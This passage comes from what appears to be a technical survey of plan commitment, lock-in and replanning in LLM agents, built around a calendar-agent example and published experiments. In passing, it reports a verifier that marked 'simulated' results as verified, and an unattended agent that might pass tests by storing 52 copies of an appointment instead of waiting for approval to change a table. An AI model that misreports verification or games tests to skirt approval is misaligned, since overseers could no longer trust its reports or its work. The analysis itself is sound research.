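The table stores each appointment's title, owner and start time, in universal time. The user then asks for weekly meetings. A weekly meeting at 9:00 in Helsinki is at 7:00 universal time in winter but 6:00 in summer. The table needs new columns for the time zone and the repetition. Every existing test still passes, because none involves a repeated meeting.

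Under strict closure, the agent must wait for the user's permission to change the table. If it runs unattended, it may work around the table by storing each weekly meeting as 52 separate appointments with the correct times. This passes the tests, but moving the meeting to 10:00 then means changing up to 52 records, and the meeting disappears from the calendar after a year.

If the agent has to justify reopening a subgoal, it writes a test that creates a weekly meeting at 9:00 in winter and checks that it is still at 9:00 in summer. The test fails, and the agent points out that the table has no columns for the missing information. The scaffold reopens item 4, and the agent adds them. The agent also has to list the other subgoals that the change affects, and it could easily forget the reminder e-mails. If it did, the old e-mail tests would still pass, but users would get a reminder only for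 the first meeting in each series.

If closure lapses when a dependency changes, the items that reopen depend on which dependencies the scaffold recorded. If the record for item 4 listed only `schema.sql`, the item would stay closed, since the request hasn't changed any file. Because the record includes R-2, the scaffold reopens item 4 as soon as someone marks that requirement as changed, though a person or a model must first notice that the request contradicts it. When the agent changes the table, items 5, 6 and 7 lapse too. The export fails its test because it was written for the old columns, so it goes back to "in progress". The day view and the e-mails pass their old tests, but they also relied on R-2, so they need new tests for weekly meetings before they can close.

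The lapse rule works best here, but only because someone wrote R-2 down. A practical scaffold can use this rule by default, let the agent reopen other subgoals by supplying a failing test, and reserve strict closure for the user's own choices, as in the decision log.

Changing a live database also requires a check at the moment of the change. Zheng and colleagues' conditions for such a migration include a safe compatibility check, a valid approval and confirmation that nobody has already applied it. The work can continue if the user edits a comment on the approval while the agent is preparing the migration, but it must stop if the user withdraws the approval.

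Later, the agent adds an index, which speeds up searches without changing the columns. A rule based on file versions reopens item 4 and the three subgoals that use the table, reruns their tests and closes them again within seconds. If item 4 also needed the user's approval to close, the same rule would interrupt the user unnecessarily, so it would be better to record the exact columns the other subgoals need.

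## How commitment devices preserve early mistakes

Lock-in often starts with a guess an agent makes in its first few steps, before it has seen much of the problem. A stored plan or task list preserves the guess, and each later step that relies on it makes the mistake harder to fix. A model might also persist with a failing approach without such a device. Experiments so far suggest that this persistence depends more on the text in the context than on any attachment to past effort, though models differ a great deal.

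### From a guess to a fact

Suppose the calendar agent has to import a company's old appointments. The files contain times such as 9:00 with no time zone. The agent guesses that the times are in UTC, but they are in Helsinki local time.

| Step | What happens | What a correction would now take |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent writes "convert from universal time" in its plan | Changing one line |
| 12 | It writes the import code and a test in which 9:00 in an old file must appear as 11:00 | Rewriting the code and the test |
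| 18 | The test passes, and the scaffold closes the item | The same, plus a reason to reopen the item |
| 25 | A meeting appears at 11:00, although its description reads "Mondays at 9", and the agent assumes that someone made a typing error | The same |
| 40 | The agent loads 3,000 appointments into the live calendar, and users start moving the wrong ones by hand | Finding out which appointments users have already moved before shifting the rest |

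At step 3 the agent may have reasoned that the times were "probably" universal, but it left that word out of the plan. By step 25 a passing test supports the guess, so a typing error seems more likely than a wrong guess. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a general pattern in which agents commit early to unstated assumptions and reuse them over many steps without checking them. *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that the evidence against an early mistake often appears much later.

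Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the main mistake through 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In the runs where they could measure when the mistake occurred, it was typically 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 runs, the transcript contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

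Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response fully removed the mistake. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem returned in another form. Restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have fixed only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the other runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

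These runs all failed, so they can't show how often agents catch an early mistake and go on to succeed. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked the records. In 59% of the runs that had human labels for the decisive error, the model placed the start of the mistake within one step of that error.

### Plans that fill gaps with assumptions

An agent can avoid some of these guesses by planning only as far as it can see. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with plans that fill every gap by assumption. In the main task, an agent had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms were connected. The observation-based agent planned a move into an unexplored room, looked around and planned again. The assumption-based agent guessed the missing connections, planned a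 route to the coin, and replanned when a move failed. In some tests it also received statistics about the buildings, for example that room 3 was west of room 8 in 83% of them.

With all three models tested, the two approaches solved a similar share of problems, but the assumption-based agents made many more failed attempts. They needed about 40% fewer model calls than the observation-based agents when given statistics, but saved few calls without them. The observation-based agents never received the statistics, so the 40% saving reflects both the extra information and the commitment to a long plan.

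Huang and colleagues also found that models treated the statistics almost as facts. They measured this in a version where the model writes a formal description of the building and an ordinary planning program finds the route. The format probably explains part of the result, because the description has no simple way to mark a connection as 83% likely, so the model has to include it or leave it out. Most task lists have the same limitation. If a route depends on five independent connections that are each 83% likely, the chance that all five exist is 0.83⁵, or about 39%, but the finished plan looks as definite as one that is certain to work.

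The assumption-based agents still succeeded because the simulator rejected every impossible move, which exposed the false assumption at once. The appointment import has no such check, so wrong times load without an error. The experiment also used only accurate statistics, so it didn't test how long a model keeps using a false one.

A mixed strategy began with assumptions and switched to observation after a set number of failures. When the model wrote the route itself, the mixed strategy reduced failed attempts and used nearly as few calls as the assumption-based one. For tasks without quick feedback, the agent can list its assumptions separately, as in a decision log, and check each one before any work depends on it. In the import, the agent would need only one step to compare an old appointment with a meeting whose time is known.

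### The tea that didn't exist

The best-known case of lock-in comes from 2025, when a Gemini model played Pokémon Blue. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its scaffold stored three main goals and several smaller ones. It summarized the history every 100 turns and compressed those summaries every 1,000 turns.

In the original game, the player has to give a thirsty guard a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, the guard wants tea. Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for the tea, which isn't in the version it was playing. The false belief came from the model's training, but Google attributes such fixations partly to the stored goals and to a second instance of Gemini that reviewed the agent's play every 25 turns. The reviewer was supposed to point out hallucinations, among other things, but it had the same context and training as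 the agent.

Google uses the term "context poisoning" for false information that has spread through the goals and summaries. It reports that undoing this could take a very long time, which makes sense because correcting one copy leaves the others in place. For a second run, the developer prompted the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several false beliefs, though the model may also have lost some useful knowledge.

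Later models get much further. Joel Zhang, who developed the scaffold, raced two models in another game and described the result in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro finished the game in 17 days and beat its hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 4 of the 16 badges. Gemini 3 Pro still lost hours because it assumed, without checking, that the in-game radio used the left and right buttons instead of up and down. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), the newer Gemini-3.6-Flash started Pokémon Red quickly, then got stuck when its long-term memory failed and it kept trying to choose its first Pokémon, although it already had one.

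### Deleting one false belief

The Pokémon runs can't show how much harm the stored goals did, because the model would have had the false knowledge even without them. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli et al., 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of stored text. The researchers left thirteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours without a task. Every hour the scaffold reset the island and the agent's context, but the agent kept its memory files. The researchers then tested the agents on four measurable goals, such as building a tall tower. Deleting a false belief from a memory file improved performance, while deleting the description of a useful technique made the agent worse at the task that required it. The model was the same in each comparison, so the stored text caused the difference.

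An agent can also correct a false entry without help. One of the thirteen had recorded as fact that a rock couldn't be placed. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and then used the rock in its towers. A failed attempt did little harm on the island, where everything returned to its place within the hour. An agent working in a live database, where a failed attempt could do lasting damage, has more reason to leave a recorded "fact" untested.

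Updating a memory with new evidence doesn't reliably remove its errors. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory wrongly placed it in the bathroom and described an empty pot as containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The update corrected the room but not the pot's contents, and that error remained after several more observations of the empty pot. A later update brought back the error about the room. *Beyond Memory* (2026) proposes checking each update against the evidence and separately testing for lack of progress, since an agent can get stuck even when its beliefs are consistent.

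### Escalation of commitment

People often invest more in a failing project because of what they have already put into it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. If language models did this too, an agent could stick with a failing approach even without a stored plan.

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials of a classic investment task with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model put $10 million into one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done over the next five years, and then split another $20 million between the two. In the original study, people were most likely to keep funding a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model instead gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the first choice itself ($4.65 million on average) than when a predecessor had ($5.18 million). When its chosen division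 had done well, the model gave it $14.41 million on average.

In 500 trials as an adviser, the model never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division. But it supported only 12.6% of the plans to move money out of one, so it may simply have objected to most proposals.

Two other conditions did produce escalation. When two copies of the model decided together as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one had the final say. This result needs caution because the published averages are inconsistent. The average share given to one division was 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.49.

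In the remaining condition, the prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed the failing division for more than twenty years. The executive had stock options that depended on the division, was going through a divorce and was paying for a child's college. The model gave the failing division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split but did not test the same decision in a neutral role. The model may therefore have been playing the character in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how an ordinary coding agent behaves.

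Newer work supports the negative results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120B for the sunk-cost effect, in which having already spent money or effort makes continuing more likely. The effect was exactly zero in nine of twelve combinations of setting, wording and assigned personality, and less than two percentage points in the other three. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reran an experiment in which people tend to stick with a goal too long, and most models behaved differently from the average person. Findings about human persistence are therefore a poor guide to what a model will do.

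### Dead-end work and wrong hypotheses

In most of these investment tasks, the model is shown the results and makes one or two decisions. An agent at step 40 has a long history of work that points in one direction, and it has to look for the evidence against it. Xiao and Yu (2026) studied this situation in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, using fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents. The agents could search and open the documents within a fixed number of calls.

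Xiao and Yu started agents with a history of ten searches along a plausible but unproductive route. A control history had the same length and format but contained only irrelevant searches. They measured how often the agent's own searches reached the documents on the productive route. Qwen3-Next reached them in every run with no history, in 87% of runs with the control history and in 23.5% with the unproductive one. Seven other models showed smaller effects, and MiniMax M2.5 showed none.

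In a separate comparison, agents saw the same earlier work described either as their own or as notes from a previous assistant. The description made no detectable difference for any model. The agents apparently continued the earlier work because it was in their context, regardless of who had started it. This is good evidence against an attachment to their own effort, and it suggests that handing a stuck task to a new agent won't help much if that agent receives the full history.

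In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, added "I'm not sure" and asked the agent to check. The table shows the effect in each experiment in percentage points.

| Model | Fall in runs that found the productive route after dead-end work | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | Fall in runs that retrieved contrary evidence after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 0 |
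| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6 | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 63.5 | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5 | 17.4 | 21.2 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0 | 21.5 | 0.5 |

The small negative numbers could be due to chance. A model's resistance to one kind of lock-in doesn't predict its resistance to the other. Claude Opus 5 lost no accuracy to a wrong suggestion but was slower to leave a dead end, while the two GPT-5.6 models showed the opposite pattern.

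The models also went wrong at different points. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to repeat the suggested name in its searches, and keyword search ranks documents containing that name higher. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the contrary evidence but opened it less often. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it but still gave the suggested answer in about 45% of those runs. Telling the models to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5, but lowered it by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5. Builders should therefore test such an instruction on their own model before adopting it.

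The models may have lost some accuracy because they deferred to the user. Their own hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects. A guess in a stored plan probably has an effect between the two, because the model wrote it but later reads it as part of its instructions.

### Stable runs can be wrong

Repeated runs might seem to offer a way to spot premature commitment, if agents that settle early behave alike. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tested this by running Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions. At the end of each step they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the context inside the model. For each question they calculated

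similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs

variability = standard deviation of the number of steps / mean number of steps

where hᵢ is the hidden state of run i, and cos is 1 when two states point in the same direction.

Questions whose runs had more similar hidden states at step 4 also had less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35. Mehta and Datta found this step and layer of the model by scanning 55 combinations, but the relationship also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions. Overlap in the retrieved text explains much of the relationship, because runs that retrieve the same text have similar hidden states and similar lengths. The relationship disappeared once the analysis accounted for this overlap, and it was also absent on the hard questions.

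The similarity measure didn't distinguish correct answers from consistently wrong ones. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions the model usually got right and 0.93 on questions where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be chance. All ten runs can agree perfectly if they make the same false assumption.

Mehta and Datta also told agents at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy, and compared this with adding neutral text of the same length. Runs with the instruction were 28% less variable than runs with the neutral text, but accuracy was nearly the same (90.8% with the instruction and 90.2% with the neutral text). Runs with no added text were 92.3% accurate and only slightly more variable than runs with the instruction. No agent in these tests was shown evidence against a choice it had already settled on, so the tests measured how consistently agents behave, not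 whether they had committed too soon.

### Planting an error to measure lock-in

The test proposed earlier for decision logs counts needless and missed switches. A builder can extend it to plans and task lists, and also measure how long a correction takes, by planting a decision already known to be right or wrong. No published study appears to have done this, but it takes only five steps.

1. Choose tasks with an early decision between two options, and save each run just before the agent decides.
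2. Plant the wrong decision. With the device, it goes where the device would normally store it, such as a plan entry that reads "old files use universal time". Without the device, the same sentence goes in an ordinary earlier message, so that both agents start with the same information.
3. Reveal contrary evidence at a fixed step. At step 20, for example, a tool result could include a page from the old program's manual, which explains that it saves local times.
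4. Record when the agent stops acting on the wrong decision and when it corrects the stored entry. Both matter, because an agent can change its next action and keep the false belief.
5. Repeat the test with the correct decision. At step 20, show a harmless doubt of similar length, such as a manual page for a different program that uses universal time, and count how often the agent reopens the decision.

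Some runs will never correct the mistake, and leaving them out would make the device look better than it is. The average delay should include them:

average delay = (1/n) × Σ min(cᵢ − e, L)

Here n is the number of runs, e is the step where the evidence appears, cᵢ is the step where run i corrects the mistake, and L is the number of steps left after the evidence. A run that never corrects the mistake counts as L. The share of such runs is worth reporting separately.

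Suppose the test gives these invented results:

| | Without stored plan | With stored plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay in correcting a wrong decision | 4 steps | 9 steps |
| Runs that reopened a correct decision | 30% | 5% |

If each needless reopening wastes 12 steps, the plan saves 0.25 × 12 = 3 steps when an early decision is right and loses 5 when it is wrong. If w is the share of early decisions that are wrong, the plan breaks even when 5w = 3(1 − w), or w = 0.375. If each step of delay also adds a step of work to undo, the loss doubles to 10 steps and the break-even share falls to about 0.23.

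To find out what is causing the delay, the builder can copy the run at the moment the evidence appears and delete different things from each copy. If the agent corrects the mistake sooner without the stored entry, the commitment device was delaying the correction. If the delay shrinks only when the earlier discussion is also deleted, that discussion is the cause. A delay that remains after both deletions points to the work already done or to something the model learned in training, as in the tea example. The same method could test the task-list reminders that, according to Anthropic's engineers, made models stick to their lists.

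The evidence should also appear at different points, such as step 10 in some runs and step 40 in others, to show whether agents become slower to correct a mistake as more work depends on it.

A model may abandon a planted decision more easily than one it reached itself, so the test should include some runs in which the model made the wrong choice unprompted. Planting can also fail for technical reasons. Xiao and Yu couldn't run the dead-end experiment on Claude Fable 5 because its safety layer blocks invented tool histories. Putting the decision in a plan file that the agent reads may avoid this problem.

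The earlier sample-size formula needs a small change here because delay is measured in steps rather than as success or failure. Detecting an average difference of d steps takes about 7.85 × s²/d² pairs of matched runs with and without the device, where s is the standard deviation of the difference in delay within pairs. With s = 10 and d = 3, that is about 87 pairs.

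## Deciding when to keep, repair or replace a plan

An agent that meets a problem partway through a task can keep its plan, repair the broken part or replan. It also needs a rule for when to reconsider its plan, because each time it does, it may change its mind. Philosophers and computer scientists proposed such rules decades before language-model agents existed. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results about how often an agent should replan, probably because they differ in what triggers a new plan and how much of the old one the agent may change.

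### Commitment in philosophy and early agent theory

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people need plans because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate their actions. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Tuesday can book a hotel and decline a lunch at home that day, but only if the decision stays settled. Bratman therefore evaluated people's habits of reconsidering plans rather than each decision to reconsider. Someone with good habits leaves plans alone most of the time and reconsiders them when certain kinds of problem arise. They will sometimes carry out a plan they would have rejected if they had thought about it again, and this can still be reasonable if the habits work well overall.

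Of Bratman's two reasons, saving time on thinking matters less for a language model than for a person, because a model can write a new plan in seconds. Coordination matters just as much, because the calendar agent's first two edits are useful only if it makes the other three.

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) considers agents who can predict that they will later want to abandon their plan. Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to steer toward them, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast. McClennen calls an agent who plans around such a change of preference sophisticated. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out without needing such a restraint. The calendar agent can predict that the e-mail test will fail after two edits. If it took this into account when it chose the save fix, the failure gives it no reason to stop. This argument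 covers only what the agent foresaw, so it gives no reason to ignore the discovery that the server clock is wrong.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff defined commitment more precisely for software agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

| Type of commitment | The agent drops an intention when | Effect on the save fix |
|---|---|---|
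| Blind | it believes it has achieved it | The agent continues even after learning that the server clock is wrong |
| Single-minded | it believes it has achieved it or can't achieve it | The agent stops once it believes the fix can't work |
| Open-minded | it believes it has achieved it or no longer has the goal | The agent stops if, for example, the user cancels the request |

Single-minded commitment seems the most sensible for a coding agent, but it depends on the agent's beliefs being correct. In the original example, the calendar agent took the failing e-mail test as a sign that the save fix was wrong, and a single-minded agent with that mistaken belief would also have dropped the fix. A scaffold can guard against this by requiring a check, such as a test run after all five edits, before it lets the agent abandon a plan as unworkable.

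How often an agent should reconsider also depends on how fast its surroundings change. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. Bold agents finished their current plan before making another, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent their time on planning that rarely made a difference. When the world changed fast, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

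The environment changes slowly for a coding agent working alone, since only the agent changes the files, and faster for an agent that books flights or shares a repository with fifteen others. But a language model can change its assessment even when nothing in the world has changed. The Tileworld results don't cover this case, because the Tileworld agent could reliably see whether a hole was still there.

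### Planning at fixed intervals

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, treat a new plan as a purchase that should pay for itself. Its benefit is the expected future reward under the new plan minus the expected future reward under the old one. Its cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

C_tokens is proportional to the length of the plan, and C_latency is the cost of the delay while the model plans. C_noise is the harm from changing plans too often, such as going back and forth between subgoals. They write it as

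C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1, and k is a constant. Frequent planning costs nothing in this respect if every plan is perfect, and a great deal if the plans are poor. The formula is only conceptual, because Paglieri and colleagues did not measure k or Q. Delay also cost nothing in their experiments, since the games waited for the agent to move.

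In one study, Llama-3.3-70B played Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game with 22 achievements, without extra training. Different versions of the agent planned at every step, at fixed intervals or never.

| Planning frequency | Score (maximum 1) | Output tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps gave the best of these scores and used less than a third as many tokens as planning at every step. Compared with never planning, it gained less than one achievement per game and used twenty times as many tokens.

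The second task shows more directly how frequent planning affects behaviour. An agent had to find a target in a network of connected points, but could see only the points nearby. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often it returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step did this most often, and agents that never planned also did it a lot. Agents that planned at moderate intervals were more consistent and reached the target more often. Some returns were justified because the agent had reached a dead end, but this is one of the few experiments to measure anything like a reversal. It suggests that having a plan reduces reversals, while constantly rewriting the plan increases them again.

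The best planning interval varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the network task when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for the model to need plans. In Crafter, constant planning clearly hurt Gemini, but partly because the model confused the plan marker with similar markers from its training. Some of the harm attributed to changing plans may therefore come from the output format or longer contexts.

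Paglieri and colleagues told models to plan only when necessary, instead of at a fixed interval, and found this unreliable because the models often planned at every step or not at all.

They then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. It first learned from 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every two to twelve steps, and was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It scored 0.387, compared with 0.298 for a version trained in the same way without plans. During reinforcement learning it planned less often and its plans became shorter. Planning improved the score only when the model had first learned from the example games. With reinforcement learning alone, the version that could plan scored 0.210, below the 0.274 scored by the version without plans.

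A second model judged that even the successful agent completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as the arrival of a monster. The remaining 39% presumably include both long plans still under way and plans dropped without a good reason.

### Revising the plan after every step

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *PilotRL*. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, but their agent updated its plan after every action. They then tested less frequent updates in BabyAI, where an agent follows instructions in simulated rooms.

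| Plan updated | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.2% | 15.8 |
| Every two steps | 62.6% | 18.2 |
| Every five steps | 53.3% | 24.5 |

These differences are large, and the agent that updated most often also took the fewest steps. But Lu and colleagues had trained the model to update at every step, so the other two settings were unfamiliar to it. A language model also simulated the rooms and judged the results. The 68.2% matches the score in their main results, which combines task completion with efficiency, so "success" here may partly depend on how short the run was.

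An agent can also wait to replan until something fails. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested this on 104 tasks using live websites. The agent wrote a list of subgoals and worked through them, and a second model call checked whether each one had succeeded. If a subgoal still failed after several attempts, the agent decided whether the plan could be saved, then either continued from the last successful subgoal or wrote a new plan. It could do this only once per task.

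With GPT-5 nano, this single round of replanning substantially raised the share of subgoals completed and the success rate. The revised plans resembled human plans less than the originals did. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched exactly fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. The agent had seen the website by then, so a plan that fit the site could be more useful than one that looked sensible in advance. Part of the gain may also come from the extra attempt. Aghzal and colleagues don't report a comparison with an agent that kept trying the old plan.

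A better plan doesn't help an agent that can't carry out the steps, for example because it can't find the right button. Replanning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash very little. That model had the most trouble carrying out subgoals, and 41.2% of its actions changed nothing on the page. Even GPT-5 nano succeeded on only 36.4% of tasks when it had subgoals based on human annotations.

### Why the results differ

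| Experiment | When the agent replans | What it may change | Best setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paglieri and colleagues, untrained model | At fixed intervals | The whole plan | Usually a moderate interval |
| Lu and colleagues | At fixed intervals | Only the steps still ahead | Every step |
| Aghzal and colleagues | After a subgoal fails | The steps still ahead, or the whole plan | One round of replanning |

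The most likely explanation is that the two papers use "replanning" to mean different things. Paglieri and colleagues prompted their agent to make a high-level plan for the task, which then replaced the previous one. Lu and colleagues' agent kept the completed part of its plan and selectively changed the rest. That is often closer to what this report calls repair, and an agent that repairs its plan at every step may change very little.

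The plans also differed in detail. A list of exact moves goes out of date as soon as the agent finds a locked door, whereas "collect wood, then build a table" stays useful for many steps. Paglieri and colleagues call this loss of usefulness plan drift and note that it affects detailed plans sooner. The BabyAI agent followed a step-by-step plan, so it had more to correct after each observation.

Training probably matters too, but it can't fully explain the conflict, because Paglieri and colleagues also trained an 8B model, which learned to plan less often as it improved. To separate these causes, a researcher could give one model the same tasks and vary only how often it updates the plan and whether it rewrites the plan or edits the remaining steps. If frequent edits help and frequent rewrites hurt, the scope of the change explains the conflict.

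Until someone runs that test, a scaffold can check at every step whether the plan still fits the latest results, which takes little compute, and let the agent change the plan only when the check fails. The scaffold should run the check itself where possible, since prompting a model to replan only when necessary was unreliable.

### A threshold for repair

After a check fails, the agent must choose between repairing its plan and replanning. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) derives a rule for this choice from a mathematical model, without new experiments on agents. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect.

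The damage, d, is the share of the remaining plan that is broken or depends on a broken step. If a plan has n steps left and the finished task is worth V, the three options are worth

repair: V − quality loss(d) − repair cost(d) − σ × steps changed by repair

replan: V − replanning cost − σ × steps changed by replanning

abandon: W.

σ measures how much changing one step disrupts everyone who relies on the plan, such as a manager who approved it or another agent working from it. W is the value of giving up or handing the task to a person. As damage increases, repair takes more work and gives a worse result, but replanning takes the same work however much is broken. Repair is therefore better only up to some level of damage, beyond which replanning is better.

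Tewari's baseline example has 30 steps and a replanning cost of 3. Repair costs 6d^1.2 and loses 8d^1.5 in quality. Replanning changes 0.8 of the plan, or 24 steps, while repair changes 0.25d of it, or 7.5d steps. Repair and replanning are equally good when

6d^1.2 + 8d^1.5 + 7.5σd = 3 + 24σ.

| Price per changed step, σ | Repair beats replanning up to a damage of |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 |
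| 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.67 or more | 1 (always) |

Suppose a fault affects 12 of the 30 steps, so that d is 0.4. Repair takes about 2.0 in effort and loses about 2.0 in quality, a total of 4.0 compared with 3 for replanning. With no penalty for changing steps, the agent should replan. But repair changes 3 steps and replanning changes 24, so a penalty of 0.05 per changed step makes repair better. At a penalty of 0.25, the totals are 4.8 for repair and 9 for replanning.

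"Always" refers only to the choice between repair and replanning. In one of Tewari's examples, the finished task is worth 40 and abandoning it is worth 30. At a price of 0.67, an agent that can abandon the task should stop repairing and hand it over when the damage passes about 0.60.

The threshold for replanning falls as replanning takes less effort. If making a new plan takes no effort and nobody minds the change, the threshold is zero and the agent should replan after every disturbance. Tewari concludes that builders should penalize agents for each step they change, because agents that can replan easily will otherwise rewrite plans that other people rely on.

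### Dependencies, repeated repairs and diagnosis

How far a fault spreads depends on how the steps are connected. If each of 30 steps depends on the one before, a fault in a random step affects 15.5 steps on average, including the faulty one. If the plan is instead three independent chains of ten steps, the average is 5.5. The first average is 0.52 of the plan and the second is 0.18, which are above and below the 0.32 threshold that applies when changes carry no penalty.

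The position of the fault matters as much as the average. In the single chain, a fault in any of the last nine steps affects at most nine steps, so repair is better. Replanning is better for any earlier fault. In the three chains, only a fault in the first step of a chain affects enough of the plan to make replanning better.

The calendar refactoring in the earlier section on task lists has nine active items. If the week view needs a different approach, that affects its own item, the deletion of the old functions and the final test run. A fault in `times.py` affects eight items, because everything except the first set of tests depends on it. A scaffold can count the affected items if each item lists the ones it relies on. The count is an upper limit, because the other items may not need to change if the repaired `times.py` still accepts the same calls.

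Repeated repairs can also make a plan worse. Tewari assumes that each repair adds a lasting cost, called patch debt, which only a new plan removes. When this debt grows large enough, the best policy is to repair a limited number of times and then rebuild. When any change has a fixed cost, the best policy also leaves small mismatches unrepaired. Both results seem plausible for software, where a program with five workarounds is hard to extend. But Tewari acknowledges that a repair that tidies up the design can reduce the debt.

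The agent may not know how bad the damage is. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6, and changing the plan carries no penalty. An agent that can't find out which should replan. If it can find out first, it will repair in the mild case and save about 2.4 units of effort, so the information is worth about 1.2 units on average. That is 40% of the effort of replanning, enough to justify a test run or a search through the code. If the agent already knows the damage is above the threshold, a more exact measurement has no value because it will replan either way.

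### What noisy judgement adds

Tewari defines V as the value of the best plan available after the fault and assumes that successful replanning finds it. He points out that this favours replanning. An appendix partly addresses the problem by allowing replanning to fail with some probability, but it doesn't cover cases where an agent succeeds in writing a new plan and wrongly rates it above the old one.

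If we change the baseline so that a new plan is worth 2 less than the best one on average, or 5% of the task's value, the threshold with no penalty for changes rises from 0.32 to 0.47. If replanning also uses no resources, the threshold is 0.24 instead of zero. When new plans fall short of the best one, even an agent working alone, with no need to coordinate, has reason to keep a plan that is still mostly sound.

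The choice between plans has its own errors. Suppose two plans are equally good, but the agent's estimate of each has a random error with standard deviation s. It switches if the new plan's estimate is higher by more than a margin m. The chance of a pointless switch at one review is

P = 1 − Φ(m / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also shows what the margin costs when the new plan really is better, by 2s.

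| Margin, m | Pointless switch at one review | At least one in ten reviews | Switch at one review to a plan that is better by 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99.9% | 92% |
| 2s | 7.9% | 56% | 50% |
| 3s | 1.7% | 16% | 24% |

The ten-review column assumes that errors are independent between reviews, so it overstates the problem if a model tends to repeat the same judgement. A margin of 2s prevents most pointless switches at a single review, but an agent that reviews its plan ten times will probably still make one. A larger margin reduces this risk but also makes the agent miss real improvements. Reviewing only when there is new evidence avoids many pointless switches without raising the margin.

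A builder can estimate the noise s by having the model rate the same two plans several times from a saved context. The earlier model of the trade-off between switching and dead ends assumed that the agent knew how much evidence was enough to leave an approach. A margin based on the measured noise is one way to set that threshold.

### Repairing disrupted travel plans

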